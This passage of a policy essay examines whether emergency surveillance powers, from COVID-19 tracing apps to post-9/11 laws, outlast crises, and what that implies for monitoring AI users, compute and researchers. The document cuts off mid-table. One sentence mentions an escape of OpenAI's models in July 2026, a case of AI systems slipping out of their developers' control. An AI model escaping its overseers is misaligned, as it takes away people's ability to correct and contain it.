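| Germany, Luca | Police in Mainz used it unlawfully to find witnesses | Became a payment app |
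| Germany, Corona-Warn-App | None known | Dormant since June 2023 |
| Israel, security service phone tracking | Built on an existing counterterrorism tool | COVID-19 use ended in December 2021; the tool remains |
| China, health codes | Officials in Zhengzhou used them to stop protesters | National travel code closed in December 2022; some local codes became general-purpose |
| South Korea, phone and card records | Mainly contact tracing | The power remains in permanent law |

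Singapore's TraceTogether system shows that data collected in an emergency can be put to new uses without the system becoming permanent. Ministers had promised that the data would be used only for tracing infections. In January 2021, when nearly 80 percent of residents were using the system, a minister told parliament that ordinary criminal law let the police demand the data. After a public outcry, parliament limited police access to seven kinds of serious crime, and the system closed two years later.

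Australia's federal government protected contact-tracing data better than Western Australia did, because it acted earlier. The federal government made it a crime to use data from its COVIDSafe app for anything except contact tracing, and required deletion once the app was no longer needed. Officials also had little reason to keep the app, which had cost more than 21 million Australian dollars and found only two infected people whom human contact tracers had missed. Western Australia banned other uses of data from its check-in system only after police had used the data.

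In Germany, the Corona-Warn-App kept records of encounters on people's phones, so there was no central list of contacts for the police to request. The Luca app let health offices decrypt the guest lists of restaurants and bars. Federal law prohibited using those lists for criminal investigations, but the police in Mainz got the data from a health office. This suggests that a technical limit protects people better than a legal one when an official ignores the law or does not know it.

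The Israeli and South Korean cases are harder to classify. Israel's internal security service had been collecting phone data since 2002 and briefly used it to trace infections. When the tracing ended, the service kept the data and its original purpose for collecting it. South Korea had given its health officials access to phone locations and card payments after a 2015 outbreak of MERS, another coronavirus. That law is lasting, but officials use its powers only during outbreaks. Because outbreaks keep happening, it would be odd to call the law entrenched.

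Many COVID-19 laws also ended on time. Most of the temporary powers in Britain's Coronavirus Act expired after two years, in March 2022, and parliament had removed some earlier. De Vries and Molloy, in *From anti-terrorism legislation to COVID emergency laws*, reasoned from the experience of terrorism laws that expiry dates could restore democratic control only if they came with good, evidence-based reviews. Britain's experience suggests that the clear fading of a crisis may be enough on its own to end temporary powers.

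### Which measures ended, and which ones get studied

These measures differ most clearly in whether the danger had a visible end. During the pandemic, people could see hospital wards emptying, and they grew tired of scanning codes at every shop. Australia's legal measures for the two world wars also stopped once the fighting did. Nobody could point to a similar end to terrorism, and the sponsors of Germany's 2020 law no longer expected one.

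Who noticed the measure also mattered. The British detainees had lawyers and a strong claim to their freedom, and TraceTogether was on nearly everyone's phone. Most people whose connections pass through a French algorithm will never know whether it flagged them, so they have less reason to go to court or complain to a politician. A measure's usefulness mattered less than one might hope. Australia kept a detention power for 17 years without using it. The United States lost a chemical programme that its own security officials considered essential.

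Voting rules decided the outcome in Canada and in the chemical case, because supporters needed a new vote to extend the powers and could not get it. But Germany, France and Australia also required new votes, and supporters won them easily. A deadline gives opponents a chance to end the powers only if they have enough votes, or if one senator can hold up a bill.

We cannot estimate from these cases how often temporary powers end, because surviving powers attract new reviews, court cases and articles every few years and lapsed ones do not. The Canadian and British examples are well known partly because they are exceptions. There may also be a bias in the other direction, since legislators tend to attach expiry dates to the powers they find most troubling, and these may be easier to end than the many that never had a date. A full count of COVID-19 laws would probably show many more powers ending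 than the counterterrorism record suggests.

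## Why do temporary powers last, and do sunset clauses help?

In *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), the economic historian Robert Higgs gave the best-known explanation of why temporary powers last. He found that the American federal government grew during the two world wars and the Great Depression and shrank afterwards, but never to the size it would have been without the crisis. He called this the ratchet effect.

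Higgs cared more about a government's powers than its spending. In 1917, for example, Congress passed the Trading with the Enemy Act to control wartime commerce. In March 1933, with the country at peace, President Franklin Roosevelt used it to close every bank in the United States. Higgs thought crises leave behind laws, agencies and precedents that later officials can use, and a public that expects more from government. He also argued that governments hide the cost of crisis measures by giving orders, such as conscription and price controls, instead of raising taxes.

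### Five causes, and how to test them

Temporary powers may last because officials expect more blame for an attack than for lost liberty. A senator who votes to end a surveillance power could face attack ads after the next bombing, while people whose messages an agency searched improperly may never find out. If this explanation is right, retiring members of Congress should vote against renewal more often than similar members who face close elections.

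Legislators' reluctance to take a position does not by itself explain why temporary powers last. Lauenroth (2025), in *The Critical Nature of Sunset Provisions in National Security Legislation*, describes congressional leaders who privately agreed with the 2011 air campaign in Libya but refused to authorize it. Leaders this reluctant should let temporary powers lapse, because renewing them takes a vote. But Congress extended the post-9/11 powers at most of their deadlines, so members probably either feared a lapse more than they feared voting or thought the powers were useful.

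The agency that uses a power usually holds most of the evidence on whether it works. The 9/11 Commission wanted the president to show that each power materially improved security before Congress kept it. But FindLaw's *The Important But Flawed USA Patriot Act* reports that, as the first deadline approached, the Justice Department had not met requests for a comprehensive report on the expiring provisions.

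We can test this explanation by looking at what legislators do after an independent reviewer sees the secret files. The American phone records programme fits it well, since Congress kept renewing section 215 until a leak and an outside review showed how little the records had achieved. But Australia's parliament kept a detention power for eight years after the official monitor had found no need for it, which the explanation does not account for well.

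Supporters of temporary powers often treat the absence of attacks as proof that the powers work. McCarthy (2005), a former terrorism prosecutor, told the Senate that nearly four years without an attack on American soil had made the Patriot Act "a good proven idea." He compared it to a vaccine, which nobody would withdraw just because a few years had passed without an outbreak.

Four years without a major attack are only weak evidence that a surveillance power works. The evidence for vaccines is much stronger because researchers have compared people who received them with people who did not. Suppose the yearly chance of a major attack is 10 percent without the power and 5 percent with it. The chance of four years without an attack would be 66 percent if the power did nothing and 81 percent if it halved the risk. Someone who initially thought both equally likely should then be only 55 percent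 confident that the power works. To test whether supporters are reasoning badly, we could ask them in advance what would count as failure. If they would cite an attack as a reason for more surveillance and a year without one as a reason to keep the power, neither outcome could change their minds.

A monitoring system gives its staff, its contractors and the other agencies that come to rely on its databases a reason to defend it. Archbridge Institute's *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws* finds something similar in American states that adopted regular sunset reviews of their agencies in the 1970s. The reviews became routine, and the agencies learned how to survive them.

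If this were the main cause, large and expensive systems should outlast small ones of similar value, but the security cases do not show that. Australia's questioning power needed almost no staff and has lasted 23 years, while the American chemical security programme expired despite having inspectors and thousands of regulated sites. The evidence for this explanation is so far weaker than its popularity suggests, though a proper test would compare many more systems and include lobbying records.

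A temporary measure may last because people get used to it. That is not always bad, since they may find it better than they feared. Ginsburg and colleagues discuss a smoking ban in Champaign, Illinois, as an example of how a temporary law can let people try a new arrangement before committing to it.

To test whether people get used to a power, pollsters would have to ask the same people about it over many years. The nearest evidence suggests that they don't. The Pew Research Center found that 55 percent of Americans thought it necessary to give up some civil liberties to curb terrorism soon after the September 11 attacks, but only 40 percent did in 2011. The surveillance laws lasted despite this decline. People may have stopped paying attention to them without coming to like them. The poll also asked about liberties in general, so it could have missed growing acceptance of a particular power.

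### The case against the ratchet

The law professors Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule think the ratchet theory is mostly wrong. In *Accommodating Emergencies* (2003), they object that its supporters have not identified a convincing mechanism. If a legislature can expand a power when danger rises, they argue, it should also be able to reduce that power when danger falls. They also doubt that people's preferences adapt in only one direction, and point out that liberty can ratchet too, when protections granted in one period become hard to remove in the next.

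American history gives some support to the view that crises do not always reduce liberty permanently. In 1918 the socialist leader Eugene Debs was sentenced to ten years in prison for an antiwar speech that the courts would now protect. Americans have more freedom of speech today than they did before the First World War, despite that war and the crises that followed.

Some temporary powers may also be worth keeping. A crisis can reveal a danger that the old law ignored, and going back to that law would then be a mistake. Replying to criticism from the law professor Mark Tushnet, Posner and Vermeule (2004) argue that mainstream support for more security may come from people simply reassessing the harms, without any panic.

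*Emergency Lawmaking after 9/11 and 7/7* (Vermeule, 2008) examines what powers executives obtained after attacks. In September 2001 the White House asked Congress for authority to use force against any future "terrorism or aggression," but Congress limited it to those responsible for the attacks and anyone who harboured them. The administration also wanted to detain foreigners indefinitely on national security grounds without court review, but Congress allowed only seven days, with court review. After the London bombings of July 2005, Tony Blair's government tried to extend detention without charge from 14 days to 90. Parliament allowed 28, subject to yearly renewal, and a later government let the limit fall back to 14 in 2011.

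*Vermeule on Emergency Lawmaking*, a post on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, adds that fear of overreach often leads to later laws that soften the first one, as when Congress added privacy protections to the Patriot Act in 2006. These examples count against the idea that legislatures always panic. They are weaker evidence about whether emergency powers last, because a law that is narrow when it passes can later be used more broadly. According to Lauenroth, presidents have cited the 2001 authorization nearly forty times to justify force against groups in countries as far apart as Niger, Yemen and Lebanon.

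There is also a better explanation for why temporary powers last than Posner and Vermeule allow. Lauenroth quotes the lawyer Neal Katyal, who describes a "ratchet-and-lock" scheme in American law. Congress can give the president a power by simple majority. The president can then interpret it broadly, rely on the courts to defer, and veto any bill to take it back, and Congress can override the veto only with two-thirds of both houses. Congress can still take a power back, as it did with its 2002 authorization to invade Iraq, which had no expiry date. A president cited that authorization to justify killing an Iranian general in 2020, and Congress repealed it in December 2025, 14 years after the United States had formally ended the war.

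The ratchet theory therefore seems too strong as a general rule but plausible for some kinds of power, such as secret surveillance. Debs's imprisonment was public, and nearly a million people voted for him while he was in prison. Secret surveillance has no publicly known victims to campaign against it.

### Should judges defer in an emergency?

Posner and Vermeule conclude that courts should usually defer to the executive in emergencies because officials know more about the threat and can act quickly, while judges are generalists who see only what the parties show them. They also argue that a mistaken ruling could cost lives. Their paper *Emergencies and Democratic Failure* adds that democracy is no more likely to fail in an emergency than in normal times, and that judges are less able to correct a failure during an emergency.

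The best reply is that the executive can misuse its advantage in information. In 1944 the Supreme Court deferred to the government's claim that military necessity justified removing Japanese Americans from the West Coast. Government lawyers had not told the court about a naval intelligence report that undermined the claim, as Katyal acknowledged in 2011 when he was acting solicitor general.

Judges can also defer to the government on one question but not another. In 2004, most judges on Britain's highest court accepted that there was an emergency but still ruled against indefinite detention.

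Posner and Vermeule's argument is about courts, so someone could accept it and still want expiry dates. If judges defer to the executive, legislators have to do more of the checking.

### Berman's paradox

In *The Paradox of Counterterrorism Sunset Provisions*, Berman (2013) argues that sunset clauses make the problem worse. After an attack, some legislators want to act but worry about civil liberties. A sunset clause reassures them that Congress can correct any excess once the crisis has passed, so they vote for a harsher law than they would otherwise accept. But when the expiry date arrives, Congress does not make the expected correction, and the law stays in force.

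Berman argues that sunset clauses fail because their supporters misjudge how the world will have changed by the expiry date. They may expect fear to have faded, for example, when the threat still seems just as serious. They also underestimate how far the president dominates counterterrorism policy. The clause therefore helps to entrench the policy mistakes it was meant to prevent.

There is good evidence that politicians use sunset clauses to win votes, as the Australian government did with its questioning law. During the fight over renewing the Patriot Act in late 2005, the ACLU, a civil liberties group, described reports that Vice President Dick Cheney had stepped in to secure a four-year sunset on three powers while party leaders were looking for support. A sunset date can also draw attention away from the rest of the law. CDT's *PATRIOT Act Sunsets* (2004) notes that some of the provisions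 due to expire were uncontroversial, while some of the most controversial were permanent.

But the White House strongly opposed the original Patriot Act sunsets, and House Republicans insisted on them. The president's negotiators did not think the sunsets were helping him get a harsher law. They may have believed, probably correctly, that Congress would have passed something similar without them.

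Lauenroth makes a related objection. Congress overreacts to attacks, he argues, and sometimes adds a sunset because it knows it may be overreacting, so the harshness and the sunset have a common cause. He points to the 2001 and 2002 authorizations of force, which were permanent and caused serious problems. These examples show that Congress can pass bad laws without sunsets, but sunsets could still affect how many it passes.

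### What an expiry date can do

Lauenroth argues for sunsets on the grounds that they reduce the votes needed to end a power. Ending a permanent power over the president's objection takes two-thirds of both houses. Opponents can end a temporary one with only half of either house, or with 41 senators if supporters cannot get around the filibuster. Congress can also attach new limits to a renewal, and a president who vetoes them loses the whole power.

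He expects the threat of expiry to make officials interpret their powers narrowly and explain them openly. The 2024 renewal of Section 702 partly supports this, because the government released an unusual number of documents beforehand and accepted new limits on FBI searches. But an expiry date did not prevent the secret expansion of Section 215. The threat works only if legislators can learn about abuses, a point made in a Just Security article.

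Lynch (2017), in *The Virtue of Sunsets?* on the legal site Lawfare, defends sunset clauses more reluctantly. She had spent ten years on the House Judiciary subcommittee that handles surveillance laws, and she disliked expiry dates. House members had to vote at least seven times in 2011 to keep three powers from expiring, and the agencies had to prepare for a shutdown at each deadline. Still, she conceded that sunsets force Congress to legislate and make members learn how secret programmes work. Without the 2015 deadline, she thought, the phone records programme might have continued unchanged after the Snowden leaks.

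Time limits on government powers are much older than modern surveillance. The US Constitution forbids Congress to fund the army for more than two years at a time. Alexander Hamilton argued in *The Federalist* that each new vote would give the opposition a chance to warn the public. *Temporary Legislation* (Gersen, 2007) uses this history to argue that temporary laws are a sensible response to new and uncertain risks. They let Congress act while the public is frightened, then decide on a lasting policy when it knows more and the fear has had time to fade. Officials and lobbyists who will need another vote also have more reason to be honest. Kysar (2011) disagrees, arguing that temporary laws tend not to give legislators better information or more flexibility.

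Gersen concludes that neither automatic renewal nor automatic expiry is the norm. Congress let a ban on some assault weapons expire in 2004, but it extended a tax credit for hiring certain workers despite extensive evidence that the credit had little effect. He also notes that, at least anecdotally, a permanent law is harder to pass than the same law with an expiry date, which is close to Berman's starting point. A sunset clause can also protect a law between deadlines, because opponents have little reason to spend a year fighting for repeal if the law may expire the year after.

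### When does a sunset clause backfire?

Berman and her critics are arguing about two effects that work in opposite directions, and a simple model can show which one is larger. Suppose a legislature is considering a harmful bill that would let the police search people's stored conversations with AI models. With a sunset clause, the bill has a 0.9 chance of passing and a 0.9 chance of surviving each of five renewals. The chance that it is in force at the end is

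0.9 × 0.9⁵ = 0.53.

Without the clause, more legislators are worried, so the bill has only a 0.5 chance of passing. But once it has passed, it stays in force unless somebody repeals it, and it has a 0.97 chance of escaping repeal in each of the five periods. The chance that it is in force at the end is

0.5 × 0.97⁵ = 0.43.

The sunset clause has made the harmful law more likely to last, even though it makes the law easier to end at every stage after it passes.

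More generally, let P be the chance of passage with the clause and p the chance without it. Let s be the chance of surviving each renewal, r the chance of escaping repeal in each period, and n the number of periods. The clause backfires when P × sⁿ is greater than p × rⁿ, which we can rearrange as

P / p > (r / s)ⁿ.

A sunset clause backfires when it raises a power's chance of passage by a larger factor than it lowers its chance of survival. Here it raises the first by a factor of 1.8 and lowers the second by a factor of about 1.45, so it backfires, but changing any one of several numbers reverses the result.

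| Change | In force at the end, with sunset | In force at the end, without |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 0.53 | 0.43 |
| Chance of surviving each renewal falls from 0.9 to 0.8 | 0.29 | 0.43 |
| Chance of passage with a sunset falls from 0.9 to 0.7 | 0.41 | 0.43 |
| Chance of passage without a sunset rises from 0.5 to 0.8 | 0.53 | 0.69 |

The last row probably best matches the weeks after a major attack. If a bill is almost certain to pass anyway, a sunset clause can't raise its chances much, and the chance to end the law later is worth having. Berman's effect should be strongest for bills close to failing, like the Australian questioning law. Even after an attack, though, a sunset clause could persuade legislators to accept a harsher text. The model leaves this out because it compares two versions of the same bill.

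The answer also depends on whether we care about the law's status at the end or its total time in force. In the second row, where renewals are harder to win, a sunset clause makes the law less likely to be in force at the end. But the clause also makes the law much more likely to pass, so over the initial term and the five periods that follow, the law is in force for an average of 3.3 periods with the clause and 2.8 without it. A sunset clause could therefore reduce entrenchment and still increase the total amount of surveillance.

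### What data would settle it?

The best available estimate of how sunset clauses affect a bill's passage comes from *Sunsets and federal lawmaking*, in which Fagan and Bilgel (2015) studied bills in the Congress of 2007 and 2008. Legislators may add a sunset to a bill that is already in trouble, so a simple comparison of bills with and without sunsets could mislead. Fagan and Bilgel therefore looked for a factor that affects whether a legislator includes a sunset but not whether the bill passes, and chose the legislator's number of children. They found an average effect of sixty percent across all bills, but only about twenty percent for the bills that had a sunset.

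If we read these figures as relative increases, a sixty percent rise would lift the chance of passage in the model from 0.5 to 0.8, and the clause would still backfire, by 0.47 to 0.43. A twenty percent rise would be far too small for it to backfire. Neither figure deserves much confidence here, since the number of a legislator's children is an unusual basis for an estimate and most bills have nothing to do with security. Researchers could get a better estimate by collecting security bills that legislators considered both with and without an expiry date, and recording who changed their vote.

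To estimate the chance that a power survives a renewal deadline, researchers would need a definition of survival and a list of every temporary security power, including those that lapsed unnoticed. The post-9/11 surveillance powers expired at three of their 20 deadlines, a survival rate of 85 percent. At that rate, the model gives a 0.40 chance that a law with a sunset clause is in force at the end, slightly less than without the clause. But only one of the three expiries has ended a power for good so far. Counting only that one raises the survival rate to 95 percent and the final chance to 0.70, which makes the law much more likely to be in force with the clause than without it. Many of the deadlines were also only weeks apart, so their outcomes were hardly independent.

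The chance of escaping repeal is the hardest to estimate, because nobody seems to have counted how often legislatures repeal permanent security powers. But Congress did repeal one in 1971, a 1950 power to detain suspected spies and saboteurs during an emergency, even though no expiry date forced a vote. A useful count would start with all the permanent powers passed in a given decade and follow each one until repeal.

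A study of sunset clauses would also have to follow what agencies do after a law ends. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, notes that the NSA stopped one bulk collection programme in 2011, probably in part because it could get much of the same data overseas under looser rules. The FBI could use national security letters in place of some section 215 orders. An agency may therefore keep a power in practice by using a different legal authority after the original law expires, and a study that counted only laws would record the expiry as a success for the sunset clause.

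## Does the comparison with terrorism hold, and could lasting monitoring be justified?

Counterterrorism monitoring since 9/11 is a good guide to how the monitoring of AI users might last, but it tells us little about inspections of large data centres. Nuclear secrecy is a closer comparison for the monitoring of researchers. Lasting monitoring might still be justified, because the danger might last too.

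### Where AI looks worse than terrorism

Neither terrorism nor AI risk has a clear end. Nobody will be able to announce that developers have trained the last dangerous model. Some specific dangers do end, such as the weaknesses in today's encryption. A law about one of them could expire when the danger ends, but a law about "AI risk" has no comparable end point.

Much of the evidence about both terrorism and AI risk is secret. Outsiders can check some claims about AI more easily than claims about a terrorist plot, because they can test any model that the public can use. But they cannot test unreleased models, where new dangers will probably appear first.

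The biggest difference is that AI makes stored data far easier to search. Ball, who worked on The Guardian's reporting of the Snowden documents, points out that the NSA then collected much more than it could analyse. He argues that existing language models could now combine data from separate sources and analyse it as it arrives. The philosopher Seth Lazar told him that people still enjoy their liberties "solely on the basis of the good fortune of incompetence."

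Suppose an agency has stored a billion conversations. At one minute each, reading them would keep more than 9,000 people busy for a year. A language model could read them all for $1 million, at a tenth of a cent per conversation.

Privacy International's *Artificial Intelligence Agencies*, published in November 2026, concludes that intelligence agencies probably use AI to analyse people's attitudes, map their relationships and predict their movements. The group inferred this from leaks, procurement notices and officials' public remarks, so the scale of this use is uncertain. It also found that Britain exempts its intelligence agencies from many of the rules it applies to others.

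Cheaper searches could make a monitoring system both more intrusive and longer-lasting. The NSA's phone records programmes became hard to defend partly because they found so little. A system that catches more criminals at a lower cost will have more defenders, and some of them will be right to defend it. That will make it harder to tell whether a system has lasted because it is entrenched or because there is good reason to keep it.

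### Where AI looks better

Only a few companies can train frontier models, and they need large numbers of chips that officials can count. A search for unknown terrorists has to start with a much larger group of people, nearly all of them innocent. An inspector at a large data centre can learn a lot about AI development and, with the right methods, very little about anyone's private life. This advantage shrinks as developers learn to train dangerous models on fewer chips.

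AI companies also have the resources to fight government regulation. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022) describes how they responded in 2021 when Australia planned to make internet platforms pay for news. Facebook restricted Australian news outlets and Google threatened to withdraw its search engine before they reached an agreement with the government.

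In 2026, however, both Anthropic and OpenAI gave way when officials wanted to restrict their models. Companies also have more reason to resist measures that would lose them money or staff than measures that reduce their users' privacy. Their resistance is therefore more likely to protect data centres and employees than chatbot users.

| Target | Why monitoring might last | Why it might end or stay narrow | Closest precedent |
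|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | Dangerous training runs need fewer chips each year | Few owners, visible sites, companies that can sue | Chemical plant inspections |
| Users | Companies already hold the data, AI searches it cheaply, and most people never learn that anyone looked | Warrant rules, and customers who leave | Section 702 |
| Researchers | Rivals and new ideas never run out | Researchers notice the monitoring and can protest or quit | Nuclear clearances and the China Initiative |

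Monitoring of users seems the most likely to become entrenched, mainly because searching is cheap. For compute, the most important factor is the number of sites. While that number stays small, inspections could easily lapse too early, as they did at chemical plants. For researchers, the most important factor is whether officials can define what they are protecting, which is harder for training algorithms than for bomb designs.

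### Bostrom's case for watching everyone

The best-known argument for permanent monitoring is in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it.

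For example, he imagines that physicists in the 1930s had found a way to set off a nuclear explosion with glass, metal and a battery. Other scientists would soon have discovered the method, and no government could have removed all the glass and metal. If one person in a million wanted to destroy a city and could not be deterred, there would be about 8,000 such people today.

Bostrom's hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world changes in certain ways. By devastation he means harm at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population, or a fall in world output of more than half lasting more than a decade. The present world is vulnerable because states cannot reliably stop individuals from doing things that almost everyone condemns, there is no reliable way to make states cooperate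 when their vital interests are at stake, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves.

He then considers milder remedies. Censorship only delays discovery. Restricting materials fails when they are widely available, and deterrence fails against people who do not mind being caught. Even halving the number of people who want mass destruction might reduce the risk by only 5 or 10 percent, because very few such people might be enough to cause it. He concludes that general protection would require extremely effective policing within countries and strong governance between them.

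Bostrom illustrates such policing with a "High-tech Panopticon." Everyone wears a tag around the neck with cameras and microphones, and AI interprets the recordings in real time. If the AI detects something suspicious, an officer looks at the recording and can question the wearer or send a drone or the police. The software blurs intimate body parts, and other people and AI systems watch the officers. Bostrom estimates that the system would take less than 1 percent of world output if it cost $140 per person each year.

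Bostrom suggests that governments could build a surveillance system before they need it and leave most of it unused. A reliable system would take years to build, but governments might have only days or hours to respond if a blogger explained how to turn a published laboratory result into a weapon.

### His cautions, and what the argument covers

Bostrom calls a surveillance system on standby "turnkey totalitarianism" and accepts that building one creates a risk even if nobody intends to use it. He suggests requiring several independent parties to approve any use, but leaves open whether this would work. He says almost nothing about the other costs of surveillance, so he claims to have given only one reason in its favour and no overall verdict. He later told the Oxford student newspaper Cherwell that the paper "doesn't exactly argue for mass surveillance."

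As a first step, he prefers much narrower measures. Laboratories could buy DNA from a few closely monitored suppliers instead of making it on their own machines. Suppliers could follow know-your-customer rules, and employers could check the backgrounds of staff in certain laboratories. He warns that such measures protect against only some dangers, and perhaps only for a time.

If the hypothesis is right, monitoring that persists is not necessarily a failure. Airport security has lasted more than 50 years, but that alone doesn't make it entrenched, because people can still hijack planes. Monitoring should be judged by whether the vulnerability has closed, which in Bostrom's terms happens when protection becomes affordable or the dangerous act becomes impossible again. If neither happens, the vulnerability is permanent, and ending the monitoring on a fixed date would be a mistake.

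How much of this applies to AI depends on the danger. An AI model that could help almost anyone make a pandemic virus would resemble the easy nuclear bomb. A race to build superintelligence is different, because a few companies and states have strong reasons to take risks. Bostrom uses such a race as an example of this second kind of danger, and he doubts that watching ordinary citizens would help. Stronger policing at home could even worsen conflict between states. His argument therefore supports inspecting the companies and governments in the race much more clearly than it supports scanning everyone's conversations to prevent a loss of control.

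*On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* also disputes the premises, arguing that few people want to cause a global catastrophe and that technological development need not continue as Bostrom assumes. The first objection is weak if one person could kill billions with a weapon, but stronger if a catastrophe would require thousands of people to use the weapon separately.

### Repression as a catastrophe

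The economist Bryan Caplan thinks the cure could itself be a global catastrophe. In a chapter for a book Bostrom co-edited, summarized by Caplan on the economics site Econlib (2005), he asks whether it was luck that the worst regimes of the twentieth century ended quickly. Nazi rule lasted less than 13 years, and the Soviet Union and China became much less murderous after Stalin and Mao died.

Caplan thinks succession was the main weakness of totalitarian states. Such a state needs new leaders who still believe in it. Future leaders may lose that belief if they have contact with freer countries, but a state that shuts them off from those countries falls behind. A world government would have no freer countries to compete with, so he considers it the greatest political danger. He considers any technology that solves the succession problem the greatest technical danger. AI that reads every official's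 messages might be such a technology, since it could help a ruler find and remove doubters.

In an excerpt on Econlib (2008), Caplan gives a 5 percent chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge in the next thousand years and last at least a thousand years. Spread evenly, that is about half a percent per century. He admits the estimate involves guesswork, and it predates modern AI.

*Risks of stable totalitarianism*, by the career advice group 80,000 Hours, says that advanced AI, surveillance and autonomous weapons might soon make stable totalitarian regimes possible, though it considers this less likely than some other global catastrophes. It also warns that efforts to reduce other global risks could create new ways for such regimes to arise.

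Caplan's argument is strongest against a single worldwide system that can watch individuals. It is weaker against national inspections of data centres, because countries would still compete and people could still leave them. An international agency that counted chips would fall between the two. It would need little information about individuals, but it would give a few governments a shared tool that outsiders could not easily escape.

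### The stomp reflex

In *Democratising Risk* (2024), Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp worry about the "stomp reflex", governments' habit of using emergency powers to reassert their authority and hide how they exercise it. They argue that elites do panic in disasters, though mass panic is largely a myth. Their main example is the nuclear threat, which led the United States to give one person the power to launch its nuclear weapons and to create a huge system of secrecy.

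They also cite research on natural disasters. Bjørnskov and Voigt (2022), in *Emergencies*, found that disasters of similar severity killed more people in countries whose constitutions gave the executive greater emergency powers. They did not expect this, and think the most plausible explanation is that governments use disasters as a pretext to gain power. Human rights also suffered more where it was easier to declare an emergency. Countries with strong emergency powers may differ in other ways that raise death tolls, and the study does not measure how long the powers lasted. Still, the findings are a good reason to doubt that giving governments more power automatically makes people safer.

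Cremer and Kemp overstate their case when they write that there is little or no evidence that mass surveillance has prevented terrorist attacks in the United States. They are right about the phone records, but the oversight board found that Section 702 had real successes. Cremer and Kemp argue more convincingly that military agencies and large technology companies create many of the most dangerous technologies and would probably also run the surveillance. A system that monitored the public but exempted these organizations would miss much of the danger from AI.

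Instead, they would consider stopping dangerous technologies altogether. A 1976 treaty prohibited hostile uses of weather modification, and research into such uses seems to have declined. But a ban on some kinds of AI development would also need enforcement, as MIRI's draft treaty shows, so it could spare ordinary users from monitoring, but not everyone.

Cremer and Kemp want citizens' assemblies to examine proposals like these and a wider public to approve them. They argue that diverse groups make fewer mistakes than small groups of experts, and that the people who bear a risk should decide whether to take it. But public approval would be a weak safeguard after a disaster. Bostrom expects that if a few great cities had been destroyed, the public would support jailing a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. If he is right, citizens should set the limits beforehand.

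### Would inspecting chips be a just emergency measure?

The political scientist Rita Floyd offers a way to judge individual proposals, using a structure borrowed from the ethics of war. She explains in E-International Relations' *Interview* that securitization is morally permissible only with a just cause, the right intention, proportionality and a reasonable chance of success. A just cause requires a real threat to the survival of something worth protecting. The measures must also target the threat and end once it has gone.

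The chip inspections in MIRI's draft treaty are a useful test of whether lasting monitoring could be justified. Floyd (2019), in *Just Initiation of Securitization*, argues that only objective existential threats permit exceptional measures. Humanity is clearly worth protecting, so the harder question for just cause is whether AI poses such a threat. The escape of OpenAI's models in July 2026 fell well short of one. Someone who expects superintelligence within a few years could reply that the threat is already real because companies are trying to build it. On a stricter reading, a serious possibility is not yet a threat. The inspections therefore do not clearly meet Floyd's standard.

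It is also uncertain whether inspections would meet the test of right intention, because the United States or China might use them to hold back competitors. Inspections are more likely to be proportionate, since they would leave almost all individuals alone, although operators might have to reveal customers' data. They would probably work better than voluntary reports against large secret training runs, but they become less likely to succeed as smaller clusters become dangerous. They are well targeted as long as the treaty keeps its minimum cluster size.

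The inspections therefore fall short as an emergency measure, since the threat is in doubt. But Floyd's test applies only to exceptional measures, so a legislature could still pass a chip register and inspections as ordinary law, as it might for chemical plants, without proving an immediate threat to survival. Floyd argues in *When is securitization morally required* that governments have a duty to securitize only as a last resort. Ordinary law has hardly been tried for AI, so that duty could not yet apply.

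Chachko and Linos are more willing to accept emergency action. *Emergency Powers Beyond National Security* defends measures that change society permanently, but only if parties and institutions with different views broadly agree on them and the measures do not unfairly burden vulnerable groups, even indirectly. It also requires expiry dates and court review. President Bush's 2008 rescue of the car industry passes their test, while President Biden's student loan forgiveness and President Trump's border wall fail.

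A chip register with bipartisan support could meet these conditions. The June 2026 order against Anthropic would probably fail them, because it had no visible bipartisan agreement and cut off all foreign nationals. Clearance rules that shut out foreign researchers would have a similar problem.

But agreement is a poor safeguard in the weeks after an attack. The Senate passed the Patriot Act by 98 votes to 1. Chachko and Linos acknowledge that fear can produce consensus, and rely on the second condition, protection against discrimination, and the expiry date to limit the damage. Protection against discrimination would do little to stop a system that monitors everyone equally, and expiry dates have a mixed record.

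### Do modest rules prevent panic?

Some people who fear harsh surveillance want mild monitoring now, because they expect legislators to do something worse after a disaster. Bostrom makes a version of this argument, writing that a careful surveillance project started in calm times might reduce the risk of totalitarianism by replacing a more dangerous one that would otherwise start in a crisis. He gives no example of this happening.

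Britain offers a fairly good test. In 2000, after years of review, parliament passed a permanent terrorism law to replace temporary laws written mainly for Northern Ireland. It came into force in February 2001, yet that December parliament passed another law allowing indefinite detention of foreign suspects. Similarly, the United States already controlled transfers of dangerous pathogens, but Congress added much stricter controls after the anthrax letters.

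Britain might have passed an even harsher law without the earlier rules, but we can't know. Canada had no comprehensive terrorism law before 2001, and its new detention power was much milder than Britain's. That seems to count against the panic argument, though Canada also had less need for a new power because it could already detain some foreign suspects for long periods under immigration law.

There is better evidence that early limits help, as they did with the Australian federal government's COVID-19 app. Bjørnskov and Voigt's finding that easier emergency declarations do more harm to rights also suggests this. Both support deciding in advance what officials may not do, but they give much less support to building a monitoring system in advance in the hope that it will satisfy a frightened legislature.

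Early monitoring could even make harsh measures easier to impose, since the equipment would already be in place. The best test would compare countries with and without monitoring rules after a serious AI incident, and count the intrusive powers each country added. A researcher would have to record the rules before the incident and also count the powers that legislatures rejected.

### How much repression risk is worth accepting?

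Suppose monitoring reduces the chance of an AI catastrophe by one percentage point, and lasting repression would be half as bad as the catastrophe. Monitoring would then do more good than harm only if it raised the chance of lasting repression by less than two percentage points. At two points, the expected harm would equal the expected benefit, because 2 × 0.5 = 1.

The one point depends on how likely the catastrophe is and how much of the risk monitoring can remove. Let p be the chance of catastrophe without monitoring, e the share of that risk that monitoring removes, and w the badness of lasting repression relative to the catastrophe. The largest acceptable increase in repression risk is

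r = (p × e) / w.

If p is 5 percent, monitoring has to prevent one in five catastrophes to reduce the risk by one percentage point. The table shows the results for other inputs.

| Chance of catastrophe (p) | Share prevented (e) | Badness of repression (w) | Acceptable added repression risk (r) |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
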